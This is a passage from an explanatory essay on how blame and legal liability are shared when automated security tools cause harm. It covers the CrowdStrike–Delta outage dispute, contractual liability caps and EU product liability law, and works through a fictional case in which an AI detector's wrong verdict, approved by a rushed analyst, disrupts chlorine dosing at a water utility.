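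A responsibility gap can make a crumple zone more likely. When investigators cannot say who was responsible for a detector's behaviour, they may blame the analyst who approved the action, because that analyst's name is on the ticket.

### Thirty seconds to approve

Suppose an analyst at an outsourced SOC has 30 seconds to approve or refuse an AI's proposal to isolate a controller. The screen shows a score of 0.97 and a plausible written reason. The AI's verdict is wrong, and she approves the isolation.

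By Matthias's standard, the analyst is not fully responsible. She controls the button, but she does not know whether the system's verdict is right, and she cannot get an answer from the control room by phone in half a minute.

However, someone chose the limit of 30 seconds per proposal, which lets the analyst handle 960 in an eight-hour shift. If she had ten minutes for each, she could handle 48, and the SOC would need 20 analysts to do the same work. The SOC's managers, and the utility that agreed the price, did not need to understand how the detector works to predict the effect of employing one analyst instead of 20. Under the deployment argument, they therefore bear most of the responsibility.

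The analyst's power to stop the system by clicking "refuse" seems to be a reason to hold her accountable, but it is a weak one unless she also has enough information, time and authority to use that power. If the SOC's instructions tell her to approve unless she sees evidence against the verdict, the person who wrote them is more responsible than she is. If she may refuse without penalty whenever she is unsure, she deserves some blame for approving an action she had not checked.

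In the Microsoft phishing trial, nearly half the analysts accepted a wrong "harmless" verdict, which is another reason not to blame her. When so many competent people make the same mistake, managers should treat it as a predictable result of how the work is set up. The trial used emails and had no 30-second limit, so it cannot give the error rate for this case.

The analyst who approves a wrong automated decision is sometimes at fault. Suppose she had ten minutes to review a proposed isolation and approved it without opening the ticket, which listed scheduled maintenance. Calling her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over, would excuse ordinary carelessness. Even if she had only 30 seconds, she should explain what she saw. Analysts often struggle to explain even their correct decisions, so the SOC should save a copy of the screen as well as ask her.

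### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-documented dispute over a harmful automatic action by security software concerns an update, not an AI decision. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new threat-detection content to its Falcon security software on customers' Windows computers. The content required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read memory outside its limits and crashed, and because it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. Many machines could not restart properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

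The crash caused by CrowdStrike's update affected more than 8.5 million computers, according to the complaint Delta Air Lines (2024) filed in a Georgia court that October. Delta alleges that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the fault. It also says that CrowdStrike sent the update without a staged rollout, in which a few machines receive a change before the rest, and had no way to reverse it.

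Delta says it had not enabled automatic updates, but CrowdStrike's update reached its computers anyway. If so, Delta thought it could block updates but could not block this kind. CrowdStrike has since let customers choose when and where to install such updates.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and says it lost more than $500 million. In *CrowdStrike Response to Delta Airlines* (2024), CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, denied that the company had been grossly negligent or had failed to test the update. He also said that Delta's competitors had recovered much faster and that Delta had turned down free on-site help. The dispute is therefore about who prolonged the disruption as well as who caused the crash.

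CrowdStrike explained the failure in a public analysis and changed how it releases updates. Its president accepted a "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference and admitted that the company had done things "horribly wrong". But CrowdStrike disputes nearly all of the damages Delta claims. The judge quoted the president's admission when she let the gross-negligence claim proceed, and this may discourage other vendors from being as frank.

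### How the contract allocated the loss

Carlinsky's letter says that the contract caps CrowdStrike's liability "in the single-digit millions". If the cap holds, Delta can recover at most about 2% of the loss it claims. Most online software contracts limit liability to the fees paid over a set period, usually twelve months, although large customers often negotiate a higher cap, according to a specialist quoted by CIO Dive. CrowdStrike's standard terms also limit liability to the fees paid, according to Business Insider.

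Delta's claim of gross negligence is one way to avoid the cap. Gross negligence means failing to take even slight care, and courts in Georgia and many other US states generally do not let a contract excuse it. A customer who can prove only ordinary negligence can usually recover no more than the cap.

In May 2025 a judge let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The surviving claims included gross negligence and computer trespass. The trespass claim rests on Delta's choice not to receive automatic updates. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge dismissed the fraud claim. But the passage it quotes from the ruling rejects only allegations about statements made before the June 2022 contract, so a narrower fraud claim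 may have survived.

The judge was unconvinced by Delta's arguments against the economic loss rule, which stops companies from using negligence law to recover losses that their contract already covers. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes her calling both companies "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have written a different contract. She was deciding only which claims could proceed, so neither side has proved its account. In June 2026 CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. According to ASIS International, CrowdStrike has also filed its own suit asking a federal court to hold Delta to the contract's limits.

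Stranded passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. A judge dismissed their suit in June 2025, ruling that federal airline law overrode their claims even though CrowdStrike is a software vendor, not an airline (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*). The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal without giving reasons, and the passengers then asked all of that court's judges to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Delta's own customers may do better against the airline, since a judge let them revive some claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

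Insurers covered some of the losses from the outage. United Airlines says that seven of its insurers paid and one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite argues that other parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

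CrowdStrike's filings, including *Commitments and Contingencies*, show about $196 million in expenses from the outage by the end of April 2026, after insurance. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects its insurers to cover them entirely. Unless Delta wins far more than the cap, CrowdStrike's customers and their insurers will have borne most of the loss.

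There is a reasonable case for capping a vendor's liability. One bad update can harm thousands of customers on the same day, and a vendor that had to pay for all the damage would charge much more or stop serving airlines and utilities. But a cap also lets the vendor save money by testing less while its customers bear most of the resulting risk. A higher cap for failures that only the vendor can prevent, such as releasing an untested update, would give it more reason to test without making it pay for a customer's slow recovery.

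### What EU product liability law changes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives some victims a claim that a contract cannot limit. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI and software that customers use over the internet, but exempts open-source software that developers supply non-commercially. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

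Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A company in Delta's position could not use it, nor could passengers who lost only time and money. A hospital patient injured because a defective update disabled equipment could have a claim.

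The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to shift blame onto an analyst. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer cannot pay the victim less because of that mistake, although it may be able to recover part of the cost from the other party. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses.

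Businesses must rely mainly on their contracts and national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped both businesses and individuals. In some cases where a claimant had proved fault, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

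### When individuals are liable

Prosecutors and regulators have pursued security chiefs mainly over what they told others, not over wrong decisions about alerts. In 2022, a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after a data breach. The judge sentenced him to probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

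The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025. A security chief who records that a tool performs badly is therefore probably at less legal risk than one who hides the problem.

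After contaminated water killed seven people in Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000, an inquiry found that the two brothers who ran the waterworks had falsified chlorine records. Both pleaded guilty to common nuisance. They were not a moral crumple zone, meaning people blamed for a failure they had little control over, because they had control and misused it. The inquiry also criticised the provincial government's oversight.

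Directors face little risk of paying personally under US company law. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by making no attempt to monitor a major risk or by knowingly ignoring warnings. The first trial of such a claim, against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, ended in March 2026. Their testimony raised doubts about how the company had monitored warnings, but Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as highly probable.

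Courts dismissed the shareholder suits against CrowdStrike's directors and officers in March and April 2026. The company has agreed to cover its directors' legal costs and any damages they have to pay, and it has insurance for part of this. European directors may face greater liability under NIS2. Analysts are rarely worth suing, and employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes. Analysts can still lose their jobs over a mistake.

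### A wrong isolation at the water utility

At two in the morning, a contractor makes an authorised change to the dosing controller at the fictional water utility. A security vendor's tool, which uses another company's language model, flags the change as an attack and proposes isolating the controller. The analyst at the outsourced SOC approves the isolation within 30 seconds.

The controller can no longer receive flow readings, so it keeps adding chlorine at the night-time rate of 100 milligrams a second. That gives the correct dose of 2 milligrams per litre while the flow is 50 litres a second. By seven o'clock the flow has risen to 125 litres a second, and the dose has fallen to 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8 milligrams per litre. The operator has mistaken the isolation for a network fault. The utility tells customers to boil their water, but some have already fallen ill.

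| Party | What it controlled | Records that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The language model, its updates and its stated limits | Model version, test results, terms of use |
| Security vendor | The detector, its default threshold and the wording on the screen | Release history, tests on industrial traffic, the alert's inputs and score |
| Integrator | The connection that let the tool isolate the controller | Design documents, change tickets, acceptance tests |
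| Outsourced SOC | Staffing, instructions and the 30-second limit | Contract, shift rotas, response times for all alerts |
| Analyst | Whether to approve, refuse or escalate | A copy of the screen, times of each click, notes and calls |
| Utility's board | Whether outsiders could isolate controllers, and money for backup arrangements | Minutes, risk assessments, results of drills |

The records could change who deserves most of the blame. If the vendor had lowered the threshold in an untested update the day before, the case would resemble the CrowdStrike outage. If the integrator had forgotten the utility's instruction to list the controller as equipment the tool must never isolate, the integrator would be largely at fault. If the control room had messaged the analyst about the maintenance, that would count heavily against her.

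Without any such discovery, the most serious mistake was probably letting an outside SOC isolate a controller without the operator's approval. The integrator built that arrangement, but the utility's management could have refused it. The board would share the blame if it had approved the arrangement after seeing a drill in which isolating the controller stopped it from adjusting the dose. Not all contracts allow this. In one of BT's managed security packages, for example, BT recommends actions that the customer can take.

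The model maker's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Its model produced the text that made the verdict convincing, but the company may not have known that anyone would use the model to protect a chlorine pump. If its terms prohibited using the model for safety decisions, more of the responsibility would fall on the vendor that ignored them. If the company had advertised the model for industrial control, it would have a much weaker defence.

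The five hours after the isolation need a separate investigation. BTW Media argues that records of a supplier's fault cannot explain how a customer recovered from it. Here, the vendor may be responsible for the false verdict, but the utility has to explain why nobody noticed that the chlorine dose had stopped following the flow. The vendor might ask for records like those Carlinsky told Delta in a letter to preserve: system logs from the weeks before and after the outage, recovery plans and tests of them, and five years of decisions about whether to upgrade its IT.

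Suppose, using invented figures, that the incident costs the utility $2 million and its contracts cap each party's liability at a year's fees: $150,000 for the vendor, $100,000 for the integrator and $250,000 for the SOC. The utility has no contract with the model maker. Even if the vendor, integrator and SOC were all at fault and each paid up to its cap, the utility would recover $500,000, or 25% of its loss. The utility and its insurers would bear the rest unless it could prove something the caps do not cover, such as gross negligence.

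A customer who fell ill would not be bound by those caps. In the EU, if the tool went on sale after 9 December 2026, that customer could claim against the security vendor by proving that the tool was defective and caused the illness. The model maker could also be liable if a defect in its model made the tool defective, and so could the integrator if it had substantially modified the tool. Tap water is probably a product too, so the customer might be able to claim against the utility. The SOC sells a service, so the customer would probably have to prove under national law that it was careless.

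Most of these claims depend on records that someone must choose to keep. Running the language model again may produce a different answer, and its maker may have retired that version, so the utility needs the original output and a record of what the analyst saw on screen. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs is too short for this purpose, because an injured customer generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, its cause and who is liable. A utility that deleted these records after six months might have little evidence left except a ticket naming the analyst.
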